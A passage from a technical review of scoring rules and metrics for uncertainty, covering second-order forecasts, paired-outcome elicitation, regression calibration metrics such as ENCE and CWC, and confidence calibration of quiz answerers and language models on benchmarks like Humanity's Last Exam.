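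S(R, Q) = average over p from Q of [ sum over y of p(y) L(R, y) ].

The penalty L(R, y) does not depend on p, so the average applies only to p(y). Write Q̄(y) for the average probability that Q gives to y. Then

S(R, Q) = sum over y of Q̄(y) L(R, y).

For any given statement, a forecaster's expected penalty depends on their belief only through its average. The sure and unsure forecasters both have an average of 50%, so any statement has the same expected penalty for both. A strictly proper rule would have to give each of them a lower expected penalty for stating their own belief than for stating the other's. That is impossible here, so no second-order rule based on a single outcome can be strictly proper.

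The theorem that Bengs and colleagues state for a finite list of outcomes is about propriety, not strict propriety. It says that no real-valued penalty L gives a proper second-order rule if either of these conditions holds:

1. L is almost continuous in the stated distribution for every outcome, and for every outcome y and all Q and R, L(Q, y) < L(R, y) exactly when Q̄(y) > R̄(y).
2. For some outcome y and some Q and R, L(R, y) < L(Q, y) although R̄(y) < Q̄(y), and the sum of L(R, k) − L(R, y) over the other outcomes k is at most the sum of L(Q, k) − L(Q, y).

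The claim about the first condition is too strong. For a yes/no event, the Brier score of the average probability, (Q̄ − y)², meets the condition but is still proper, because a learner who states Q honestly also states the best average. The proof needs a belief whose average probability of rain is below a certain threshold, but for this score the threshold is always half that average, so no such belief exists. The second condition doesn't have this problem for yes/no events, where it means that R has the lower penalty whether or not it rains. Nobody would then have a reason to state Q, even if they believed it.

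Bengs and colleagues conclude that their results rule out a large class of penalties, though not all penalties. But the averaging argument rules out every strictly proper penalty, as long as the learner can hold two different beliefs with the same average.

Many networks of this type are trained to minimise the average penalty over the stated distribution, plus a term that favours flat distributions. With the Brier score and a stated distribution Q, the average penalty for a yes/no event is

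average over p from Q of (p − y)² = (Q̄ − y)² + variance of p under Q.

This is the same improper score, squared error plus stated variance, applied to beliefs. The unsure forecaster incurs an extra penalty of 0.16 for reporting its ignorance and scores best by claiming to be certain that the probability is 50%. The additional term rewards flatter distributions, but the developer chooses its weight, and that weight determines how much ignorance the network reports, regardless of what it has learned.

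Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the mismatch between a second-order forecast and an ordinary outcome. They suggest that learners can't acquire epistemic uncertainty from outcomes alone and need a prior, an initial belief that data then update. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) follow this approach in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*. They assume that a second-order belief already exists and use a proper score to measure its uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual probabilities, and the epistemic part is the difference. For the unsure forecaster, the Brier score gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

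These numbers describe a belief but don't show whether it is justified. Hofman and colleagues therefore judge uncertainty measures by how useful they are in particular tasks. Epistemic uncertainty under the log score worked best for recognising unfamiliar inputs, and under the zero-one score for choosing which examples to label next. When a model may decline to answer, they recommend using total uncertainty under the score used to grade its answers.

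### What one outcome can reveal

Economists have studied the same limit as a problem of incentives. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025) consider a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction θ of patients a new drug helps. The company has a belief about θ, and the regulator can run one independent trial on one random patient. Payments can depend only on the company's report and the trial's result. Azrieli and colleagues prove that the regulator can elicit exactly the information contained in the distribution of trial results, averaged over the company's belief. With one patient who either improves or doesn't, that information is only the mean of θ under the company's belief.

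However, the limit disappears if different beliefs always produce different average distributions. Azrieli and colleagues use the German tank problem, named after a wartime effort to estimate how many tanks Germany had built from the serial numbers on a few of them. If an army has θ tanks numbered from 1 to θ, and the regulator sees the number of one random tank, then for any m,

P(θ ≤ m) = P(number ≤ m) − m × P(number = m + 1).

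A proper score for the tank's number therefore elicits the complete belief about θ. The same is true of yearly loan defaults if they follow a Poisson distribution with unknown rate. An analyst who is sure the rate is 2 should forecast a mean and variance of 2, while one who thinks rates of 1 and 3 are equally likely should forecast the same mean but a variance of 3.

This works only because the evaluator assumes the Poisson model is correct. If defaults might also cluster, for example because one bankruptcy causes others, then the extra variance could reflect either ignorance of the rate or confidence in clustering, and a single outcome can't distinguish them. Azrieli and colleagues find the same problem in linear models. One observation is enough if the errors are normal, but without an assumption about the shape of the error distribution, the regulator needs four observations to elicit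 the means and covariances of the coefficients.

### Two outcomes from the same situation

The proofs in this section assume that the evaluator sees one outcome from each distribution. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ from the same distribution, the evaluator can score a variance without any mean. The difference y₁ − y₂ has mean zero, whatever the mean of the outcomes, and its variance is 2σ². Half its square therefore has the expected value σ². Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, use it in the penalty

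(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²,

whose expected value is lowest only when v is the true variance.

The coin-toss example shows why the earlier proof no longer applies. If one toss decides the distribution for both outcomes, half the squared difference averages 1. If each outcome gets its own toss, the outcomes come from different distributions half of the time. In those cases half the squared difference averages 9, so the overall average is 5, the variance of the mixture. Both 1 and 5 are correct, depending on what counts as the same situation, which the evaluator has to decide.

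If both outcomes come from the same round of the simulation with four forecasters, the expected penalty is 2 for the ideal forecaster, which states a variance of 1, and 3 for the climatological forecaster, which states 2. The sign-biased forecaster, which reverses the sign of μ, also has an expected penalty of 2, because its variance is right even though its means are badly wrong. Pairs of outcomes therefore let an evaluator rank the uncertainty estimates of forecasters whose point predictions differ. The penalty is noisy, so it takes about 32 pairs for the expected difference in penalty between a stated variance of 1 and one of 2 to reach twice its standard error.

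Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that two outcomes are also enough to score answers to the question "is the variance low, medium or high?", but not to score the fourth central moment, which reflects how heavy the tails are. Four outcomes are enough for that moment. Some smooth summaries can't be scored by themselves with any finite number of outcomes.

Pairs of outcomes also distinguish the sure forecaster from the unsure one. Suppose that two days have the same chance of rain but are otherwise independent. The table gives the probabilities that each forecaster's belief implies.

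| Forecaster | Both wet | One wet, one dry | Both dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Unsure, 10% or 90% | 41% | 18% | 41% |

The evaluator can apply any strictly proper score to the pair of days as a single event with four outcomes (wet-wet, wet-dry, dry-wet and dry-dry). Under the log score, the unsure forecaster expects a penalty of 1.16 for stating their own probabilities and 1.39 for copying those of the sure forecaster. The variance of the unsure forecaster's belief is the chance that both days are wet minus the square of the chance that a given day is wet, or 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

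In the drug example, two trials likewise elicit the mean and variance of the company's belief about θ. More trials elicit higher moments, but Azrieli and colleagues find that no finite number of trials can elicit the belief's median or mode.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained models on this principle. The model predicts two independent responses to the same question, and may look at one response while predicting the other. A model that knows the probabilities gains nothing by looking. The unsure forecaster would gain a lot, because after one wet day their probability for the other rises from 50% to 82%. Johnson and colleagues measure a model's ignorance by how much it cheats in this way. They prove that cheating whenever it helps is equivalent to second-order calibration, meaning that, across all the cases where a model states a particular second-order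 distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) describes the epistemic part of a calibrated forecast as the variance of the true probability among cases that receive the same forecast. This variance caused the grouping loss in the section on rain forecasts, where some of the days marked 60% had an 80% chance of rain and the others had a 20% chance, depending on the wind. With two independent outcomes for each day, an evaluator could have measured the variance without knowing the wind. Both outcomes would have been wet on 34% of those days, compared with 25% if every day had had a 50% chance of rain.

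### When pairs exist

Scientists can repeat an experiment, and engineers can test two parts from the same batch. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives two examples from machine learning. In crowd-sourcing, several people label the same photograph. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and can sample the larger model's answer to the same question any number of times. The larger model's repeated answers show the small model's epistemic uncertainty about the larger model, not either model's epistemic uncertainty about the world.

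The calibration method in that paper can also require a lot of data. It uses several labels per case, and the number of cases it needs grows with the number of possible label combinations. With two labels per case, 10 categories give 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 categories give a million.

Tomorrow's weather and a bank's trading day happen only once, so Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest treating similar cases as if they were repetitions. In a simulation, they drew points x between 0 and 1 and set y = a sin(4πx) plus standard normal noise, so the variance was 1 everywhere while the mean rose and fell. They sorted the points by x, paired neighbours and fitted a straight line to half the squared difference in y within each pair. For comparison, they fitted straight lines to y and y² and calculated the variance from those fits. With enough points, the paired method was much more accurate,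 because the variance was linear in x and the means of y and y² were not.

Neighbours have slightly different means, which adds half the squared difference between those means to the estimate. With a = 10 and 1,000 points, the mean changes by at most about 0.13 over a typical gap, which adds less than 0.01. With 100 points, the difference in means adds up to 0.8, almost as much as the variance itself. Pairing similar cases therefore brings back some dependence on the mean, which shrinks as the cases get closer.

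Other researchers have looked for checks that need only one outcome per case. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines a model as epistemically calibrated if, among all cases where it gives the same second-order distribution, the event happens with a frequency equal to that distribution's mean. This is stricter than grouping all forecasts with the same mean. For example, it can expose a model whose 50% forecasts are right on average but too high when the second-order distribution is narrow and too low when it is wide. But it can't verify that the model's uncertainty about the probability is justified. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% every day, and a forecaster chooses at random between claiming to be sure of 50% and claiming to be torn between 10% and 90%. It rains half the time after either claim, so the forecaster passes.

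## Machine-learning regression: metrics meant to grade uncertainty by itself

Chemists train neural networks to predict the energies of molecules because the standard quantum-mechanical calculation is slow. Their test data contain one reference value per molecule, and repeating the calculation would give the same number, so they cannot use pairs of outcomes to grade a network's uncertainty estimates. They still need those estimates to know when to distrust the network. Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, suggest running the slow calculation whenever the estimated uncertainty is high.

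The log score, the standard score for such networks, combines their prediction errors with their stated uncertainty, so Busk and colleagues also evaluate the uncertainty on its own. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism*, a paper from automated-driving research, calls the log score biased towards well-performing models. Engineers and chemists have proposed many metrics to grade uncertainty by itself, but a useless uncertainty estimate can score well on each of the main ones.

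### Four uncertainty estimates for the same predictions

Suppose a network's errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 kJ/mol for the easy half of all molecules and 4 kJ/mol for the hard half, like the errors on calm and stormy days in the section on sea-level pressure. The table gives the long-run results of four methods that attach uncertainty estimates to the same predictions. ENCE is the expected normalised calibration error, explained below, and the log score leaves out the constant ½ log(2π).

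| Method | Stated standard deviation | Average of squared error ÷ stated variance | Coverage of 90% intervals | ENCE | Rank correlation with error size | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1 if easy, 4 if hard | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Constant | 2.92 for every molecule | 1 | 88% | 0 | undefined | 1.57 |
| Coin toss | 2.13 or 8.5, at random | 1 | 90% | 0.51 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Ten times too small | 0.1 if easy, 0.4 if hard | 100 | 13% | 9 | 0.60 | 48.4 |

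The third column is the measure from *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism*. It should average 1, and it does for the constant and coin-toss methods as well as the informed one. The paper goes further and tests the whole distribution of the ratio, which is chi-squared if the errors are normal and the stated variances are right. With enough molecules, this test would also reject the constant and coin-toss methods.

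The paper applied the test to a network that draws boxes around objects in street scenes. The uncertainty estimates came from dropout, running the network many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the results varied. This variation was about a tenth as large as the actual errors, and the test rejected the estimates. However, a bias in the predicted positions could also make a network fail the test.

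### Coverage and the calibration score

The coin-toss method has 90% coverage because its intervals are too wide for most molecules and too narrow for some of the hard ones. Checking several levels does not solve this problem. Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a calibration score in 2018 that compares many levels at once:

calibration score = sum over j of wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)².

Here p̂ⱼ is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast's pⱼ-quantile, and wⱼ is a weight the evaluator chooses. The score is zero when the PIT histogram is flat, so any forecaster whose errors cancel across cases can score well.

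*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The outcome always follows the standard normal distribution. For each case, the network draws a random number z from the same distribution and states a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with width |z|. The outcome divided by |z| has the same distribution as the ratio of two independent standard normal draws, which is a Cauchy distribution with width 1. The outcome therefore falls below every stated quantile exactly as often as it should, and the calibration score is zero in the long run, although the stated width is random and unrelated to the outcome.

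Kuleshov and colleagues also proposed recalibrating a network by adjusting its cumulative probabilities with isotonic regression. Levi and colleagues object that this adjustment always fits the recalibration data perfectly, even if the network's uncertainties are unrelated to its errors.

### The expected normalised calibration error

Levi and colleagues wanted a definition of calibration that did not average over cases with different stated uncertainties. They call a network calibrated if, among all cases with a stated variance of σ², the mean squared error is σ². A network rarely states exactly the same variance twice, so they sort the cases by stated standard deviation and divide them into bins of equal size. For each bin they calculate the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Then

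ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

The coin-toss method does badly on ENCE because its RMSE is 2.92 in both groups, regardless of the stated uncertainty. The constant method has an ENCE of zero, since its stated 2.92 matches the RMSE of any bin, but a chemist cannot use it to choose which molecules to recalculate. Levi and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested also reporting the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. Busk and colleagues do the same. The coefficient is zero for the constant method and 0.6 for the informed one, but it is also 0.6 for the coin-toss method because it is calculated without the outcomes.

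*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) combines the two figures into one metric, the logarithm of ENCE plus the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation. This metric is improper. In the example, a method that gives 0.9 for easy molecules and 4.4 for hard ones scores 0.48, better than the informed method's 0.51, because exaggerating the contrast raises the coefficient of variation enough to outweigh the calibration error.

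ENCE also penalizes overstated uncertainty only lightly, because it divides by the stated spread. Stating half the right standard deviation gives an ENCE of 1, while stating a thousand times the right one gives 0.999.

Even correct uncertainties give a nonzero ENCE in a finite test set, because each bin's RMSE fluctuates by chance. With normal errors and ten bins, the expected value is about 0.06 for 1,000 cases and 0.13 for 200. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, therefore estimates a realistic target by simulation. He keeps the network's stated uncertainties, draws artificial errors from distributions with exactly those standard deviations, and calculates the metric for many such sets.

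Pernot also distinguishes consistency, which is calibration among cases with similar stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration among cases with similar inputs, such as molecules of similar mass. ENCE with the usual bins checks only consistency. Before recalibration, the squared errors of Busk's network averaged only about a third of its stated variances. Isotonic regression made the network's uncertainties largely consistent, but Pernot still found errors in adaptivity when he sorted the molecules by mass or composition.

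### Ranking errors by uncertainty

If chemists only want to know which predictions to check first, they can calculate the rank correlation between the stated uncertainties and the sizes of the errors. Busk and colleagues use a related check, removing the most uncertain predictions step by step to see whether the error of the remaining ones falls. They do not expect a perfect ranking, because a highly uncertain prediction can still turn out to be nearly right. In the example, even the informed method, which uses the true standard deviations, reaches a correlation of only 0.60.

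The method whose uncertainties are ten times too small also reaches 0.60, because dividing every uncertainty by ten does not change their order. Pernot notes that the removal check has the same limitation.

A network can also improve its rank correlation by making worse predictions. Suppose that every molecule is easy, and a network correctly assigns a standard deviation of 1 to all of them. It has no rank correlation because its uncertainties never vary. If we add random noise to the predictions for half the molecules until their errors have a standard deviation of 4, and change the assigned value to 4 for those molecules, the rank correlation becomes 0.60. The coefficient of variation rises from 0 to 0.6, ENCE stays at 0 and coverage stays at 90%. None of these metrics for uncertainty alone gets worse, but the RMSE almost triples, from 1 to 2.92, and the log score worsens from 0.50 to 1.19.

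### The coverage-width criterion

Engineers who forecast electricity demand and wind power often state intervals instead of distributions. Abbas Khosravi and colleagues proposed the coverage-width criterion (CWC) to grade them. Let W be the average width of the intervals divided by the range of the outcomes, c their coverage and λ the stated probability. Then

CWC = W if c is at least λ,
CWC = W × (1 + e^(η(λ − c))) if c is below λ.

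Khosravi and colleagues suggest η = 50, which makes the penalty steep. If 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes, the criterion multiplies their width by 149. The criterion also jumps at the stated probability, so a method with 89.9% coverage scores worse than one with 90% coverage even if its intervals are half as wide.

Because CWC multiplies the width by the penalty, an interval of zero width gets a CWC of zero, the best possible value. This is true even if such intervals never contain the outcome, which makes the penalty factor about 35 billion billion. The interval score avoids this problem by adding the penalty for misses to the width.

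*Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) shows that the criterion can favour the worse forecast even when coverage is correct. In its example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is usually near one of the ends. The best central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. A forecaster who states the whole range on a random 90% of occasions and the single value 0.5 on the rest also has 90% coverage, but gets a lower, and therefore better, CWC of 0.9. The interval score ranks the two correctly, with an expected score of 0.98 for the best interval and 1.65 for the random method.

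Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion*, responded by analysing how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussing alternatives. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) adds a small constant so that the criterion is no longer zero when the width is zero. Researchers still use the original form or close variants. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses CWC as its primary metric, while *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the interval score as a closer fit.

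### The Wibbeke benchmark

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*) compares 13 metrics on 26 datasets, 16 real and 10 synthetic, using an ensemble of five neural networks trained on each. It classifies only three of the metrics as measuring uncertainty alone: coverage, the calibration score, and the average gap between stated and actual coverage over several levels. It treats ENCE, CWC and the proper scores as mixtures of accuracy and uncertainty.

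Even the three exceptions depend on the point prediction, since misplacing the centre of an interval lowers its coverage.

Wibbeke and colleagues first ranked the real datasets from best to worst by each metric. The proper scores largely agreed with one another and with the RMSE. The calibration score and similar metrics formed a second group, and ENCE agreed with it only loosely. The second group's rankings partly reversed those of the first. On one dataset, the ensemble did well on the proper scores but worst of all on the second group. Much of this is expected, because average proper scores also reflect how predictable each dataset is.

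They then recalibrated the ensembles with four published methods and counted any change of more than 3% in a metric. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. Researchers could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which metric to report.

To test the metrics, Wibbeke and colleagues generated predictions with known uncertainty and then degraded them in four ways. They multiplied the stated standard deviations by 0.9, multiplied them by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, multiplied the predictions by 0.9, and varied the predictions and standard deviations together in opposite directions. They repeated the last test 100 times. CWC, ENCE and a relative of ENCE detected the changes most reliably. Wibbeke and colleagues describe CWC as the most reliable metric overall but note its drawbacks, including the arbitrary η and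 its reliance on a single interval level. They recommend ENCE as a practical and robust choice. They also advise having at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

The 3% rule favours metrics whose best value is close to zero. When a forecaster states 0.9 times the right standard deviation, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.3%. The same error roughly doubles ENCE, from 0.06 to 0.12, with 1,000 cases in ten bins. It also lowers the coverage of 95% intervals to 92%, which multiplies CWC by about 4.5. A percentage change in the log score has little meaning, because measuring the outcome in another unit shifts every log score by a constant.

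Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 may not have made them worse. Wibbeke and colleagues drew each prediction at random around the true outcome, which makes extreme predictions too extreme on average. If the outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictions scatter around them with standard deviation 0.5, multiplying the predictions by 0.9 reduces the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21 and the expected CRPS from 0.28 to 0.26. The benchmark counts this kind of improvement in a proper score as an error in the metric.

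None of the four alterations replaced the uncertainties with a constant or shrank the intervals to points. The benchmark therefore supports using ENCE and CWC to detect moderate distortions in otherwise reasonable estimates. It does not show that they are safe for choosing between methods or for training, where a method that gives constant uncertainties or shrinks its intervals to points could score best.

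### Heavy-tailed errors

A few very large errors can also dominate these metrics. Suppose a bin contains 100 molecules, each with a stated uncertainty of 1. If 99 of the errors have a root mean square of 1 and the last error is 20, the RMSE of the bin is 2.23, so one molecule makes the stated uncertainties look less than half as large as they should be.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined how often this happens in nine published sets of predicted chemical and physical properties whose uncertainties other researchers had already calibrated. He tested each set with two statistics that should agree if the uncertainties are right. The relative calibration error, (RMV − RMSE)/RMV for the whole set, should be 0. The mean squared z-score, the figure in the third column of the first table, should be 1.

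The two statistics led to different conclusions on five of the nine sets. They respond differently to extreme uncertainties. Suppose that 99% of molecules have a correctly stated uncertainty of 1, and the other 1% have a stated uncertainty of 50 but errors of about 5. The mean squared z-score is 0.99, almost perfect, because dividing by such a large variance leaves those molecules with almost no effect on the mean. The relative calibration error is 0.78, because the same molecules dominate the average variance. Removing the largest 5% of uncertainties clearly improved the agreement for three of the five disputed sets. In the other two, the errors had such heavy tails that Pernot trusted neither statistic.

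He then checked 33 more datasets of material properties, and the two statistics agreed on only 14. In simulations with correct uncertainties but very heavy-tailed errors, a test that should have accepted 95% of the sets accepted only about 65%.

ENCE is the average size of the relative calibration error over the bins. Sorting molecules by stated uncertainty keeps extreme uncertainties out of most bins, but large errors can still fall into any bin, so Pernot expects ENCE to be unreliable for such data too. He prefers the mean squared z-score for checking average calibration, but does not consider it fully reliable. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals measured with light, mentions his finding about outliers but still uses ENCE.

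### Fixed predictions, proper scores and decisions

The simplest remedy is to compare uncertainty methods on identical point predictions, as in the sea-level pressure study. The log score then ranks the informed method first among the four in the first table. Recalibration provides this comparison automatically if it leaves the point predictions unchanged. Levi and colleagues apply a single inflation factor, chosen to minimise the log score on separate data. Busk and colleagues use isotonic regression to convert stated variances into typical squared errors, which also leaves the means unchanged.

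When the predictions differ, researchers can report a proper score together with the diagnostics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* recommends this and points out that a method can have correct coverage even if its predictions are biased. In the example with added noise, ENCE and coverage would show that the stated uncertainties match the errors, and the log score would show that the errors had become much larger.

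A third option is to choose the metric according to the decision the forecasts will inform. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) consider a person who can either use a prediction and incur a loss equal to its squared error, or decline it and incur a fixed loss λ. The best policy is to use the prediction when its stated variance is at most λ.

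For chemists, λ could be the penalty for running the slow calculation, in the same units as squared error. If λ is 4, the informed method uses its predictions for easy molecules and recalculates the hard ones, for an average loss of 2.5. The constant and coin-toss methods recalculate every molecule, for an average loss of 4. The method with uncertainties ten times too small never recalculates, and its average loss is 8.5.

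Calibration metrics such as ENCE cannot rank methods by this kind of cost in general. The cost of a decision about one molecule doesn't depend on the other molecules, whereas a calibration error depends on which molecules share a bin. The log score, however, corresponds to a weighted total of these costs. If each λ has a weight of 1/λ², and λ starts from some small positive minimum, the total cost of a prediction is its Dawid-Sebastiani score plus a constant. For normal forecasts, that score is equivalent to the log score. Schneider and colleagues object to these weights because they mostly emphasize cases where the cost of declining is almost zero. They propose choosing plausible weights and adding up the costs directly, and prove that the resulting metrics are proper. These metrics grade the predictions and the uncertainties together, since both affect the cost.

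They tested the idea on a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and should bid only when its forecast is certain enough. They ranked forecasting models by each metric and by the money earned, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median τ was −0.16 for the log score, −0.24 for calibration error, 0.09 for squared error and 0.16 for each of their two metrics. The new metrics agreed most with the earnings ranking, but only weakly, and their τ ranged from below zero to about 0.4 over repeated test samples.

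## Confidence attached to an answer: quizzes and language models

When someone answers a quiz question and adds "I'm 80% sure", the answer is a point prediction, and the 80% is a separate uncertainty estimate, the stated probability that the answer is right. An evaluator can treat "the answer is right" as a yes/no event and apply the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answer doesn't appear in this formula, so the score seems to grade confidence alone.

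### Two calibrated answerers

Answerer A is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Answerer B is right half the time, but states 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, and is right at those rates. A's average score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. B's is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on each half.

A listener can tell from B's confidence which answers to trust, but A's confidence is the same for every answer. A still scores better than B. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes from the other two terms of the Brier decomposition. B has a resolution of 0.09 and A has none, but the uncertainty term is 0.25 for B and only 0.09 for A. Everyone who forecasts rain for the same days has the same uncertainty term, because no forecaster affects the weather. In a quiz, the term depends on each person's accuracy, because the outcome being forecast is whether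 their own answer is right.

(B's 20% answers make sense only on questions with many possible answers. On a true/false question, B would switch to the other answer and be right 80% of the time.)

### Deliberate errors

The Brier score is proper for confidence if the answer is already fixed. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training language models (the systems behind chatbots) to state their confidence, proves this for its own version of the score. The model does best by stating the confidence closest to its true chance of being right.

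The proof does not cover the choice of answer. An honest answerer whose answer has probability p of being right expects a score of p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50% and best when p is 0% or 100%. Suppose someone gives the four options of a question probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Choosing the most likely option and stating 40% has an expected score of 0.24, while choosing the least likely and stating 10% has a better expected score of 0.09. Someone who gives an obviously wrong answer to every question, with a confidence of 0%, gets a perfect score of zero.

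An evaluator might try to correct for accuracy with a ratio, as in a skill score. If a is the answerer's accuracy, always stating a gives a Brier score of a(1 − a), so the corrected score is

1 − (Brier score)/(a(1 − a)).

Higher is better here. A gets 0 and B gets 0.36, which matches the intuition that only B's confidence is informative. But the divisor depends on the outcomes, which is also what makes skill scores improper, and in a quiz the answerer can change the outcomes by choosing different answers. Suppose A deliberately answers half the questions wrong and marks those answers 0%. The table shows the result, along with two other measures that the following sections explain.

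| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Corrected score | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A with deliberate errors | 45% | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.95 |

A's deliberate errors halve its accuracy, and no measure of its confidence gets worse.

### Calibration error and Humanity's Last Exam

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of confidence in machine learning. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

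ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

ECE measures only calibration, so an answerer can get an ECE of zero by always stating their overall accuracy. ECE also changes with the evaluator's choice of bins, as the reliability term for rain forecasts does.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used a variant that takes the square root of the average squared gap. Their benchmark has 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and each model states a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. The first models they tested answered 2.7% to 13.4% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 percentage points. Phan and colleagues read these errors as a sign of hallucination, in which models confidently produce false statements.

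The organisers had admitted questions only if the leading models of the time failed on them. A model that usually states about 95% confidence will have a large calibration error on such a test, and the error will fall as its accuracy rises even if its confidence never changes. For overconfident models, accuracy plus calibration error roughly equals the average stated confidence. OpenAI's o1, for example, had an accuracy of 8% and a calibration error of 83, which add up to 91, and its average confidence was 93%. The table uses this sum to estimate average confidence from figures on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026.

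| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| Model ranked second | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |
| Model ranked first | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |

The model ranked first has a calibration error 50 points lower than GPT-4o's, but judging by the sums, the two seem to state about the same confidence on average, so the improvement probably comes from knowing more answers. By contrast, the model ranked second has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but less than half its calibration error.

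*HLE-Verified* (2026), a project that corrects faulty questions and answers in the benchmark, shows how accuracy affects calibration error in a single model. On the corrected questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, so their sum hardly changed.

A low calibration error doesn't show that confidence is informative either. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0% and 100%. For o3 the calibration error was 36 with random numbers and 34 with the model's own confidence, a difference they did not consider significant. Random numbers would have cut o1's error from 83 to 45. They point out that a model can lower its error on such a hard test just by stating lower confidence.

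On GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident. It was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24. When Han and colleagues asked the model to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9 with no change in accuracy, even though the model gave no explanation. The calibration error therefore depends partly on the wording of the request.

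### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC, measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 64% of pairs and the same confidence in 32%, so the AUROC is 0.80.

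The measure uses only the order of the confidences, so B would still get 0.80 if it reported 8% and 2% instead of 80% and 20%. It therefore needs to be paired with a calibration measure. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that an agent can have high sensitivity, meaning that its confidence separates right from wrong answers well, and still be badly calibrated, or have low sensitivity and be well calibrated.

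*The future of metacognition research* explains that AUROC also depends on how good people are at the task. (Metacognition is insight into one's own thinking.) Suppose people must decide which of two clusters of dots is larger. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, each pair of clusters produces internal evidence that varies randomly around one of two averages, depending on which cluster is larger. The distance between these averages, in standard deviations, is d′. People choose based on which side of the midpoint between the averages the evidence falls, and are more confident the further it is from that midpoint.

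Two people who use their evidence perfectly, and so have equal insight into their own answers, can have different AUROCs because one sees the dots better. A person with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66, while a person with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80.

### Meta-d′

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed meta-d′ in 2012 to deal with this dependence. It is the d′ that an ideal observer with the same bias towards one response would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* gives this definition and estimates the value by maximum likelihood. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, is 1 for both of the people above. If a person has a d′ of 2 but their confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal observer's would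 at a d′ of 1, their M-ratio is 0.5.

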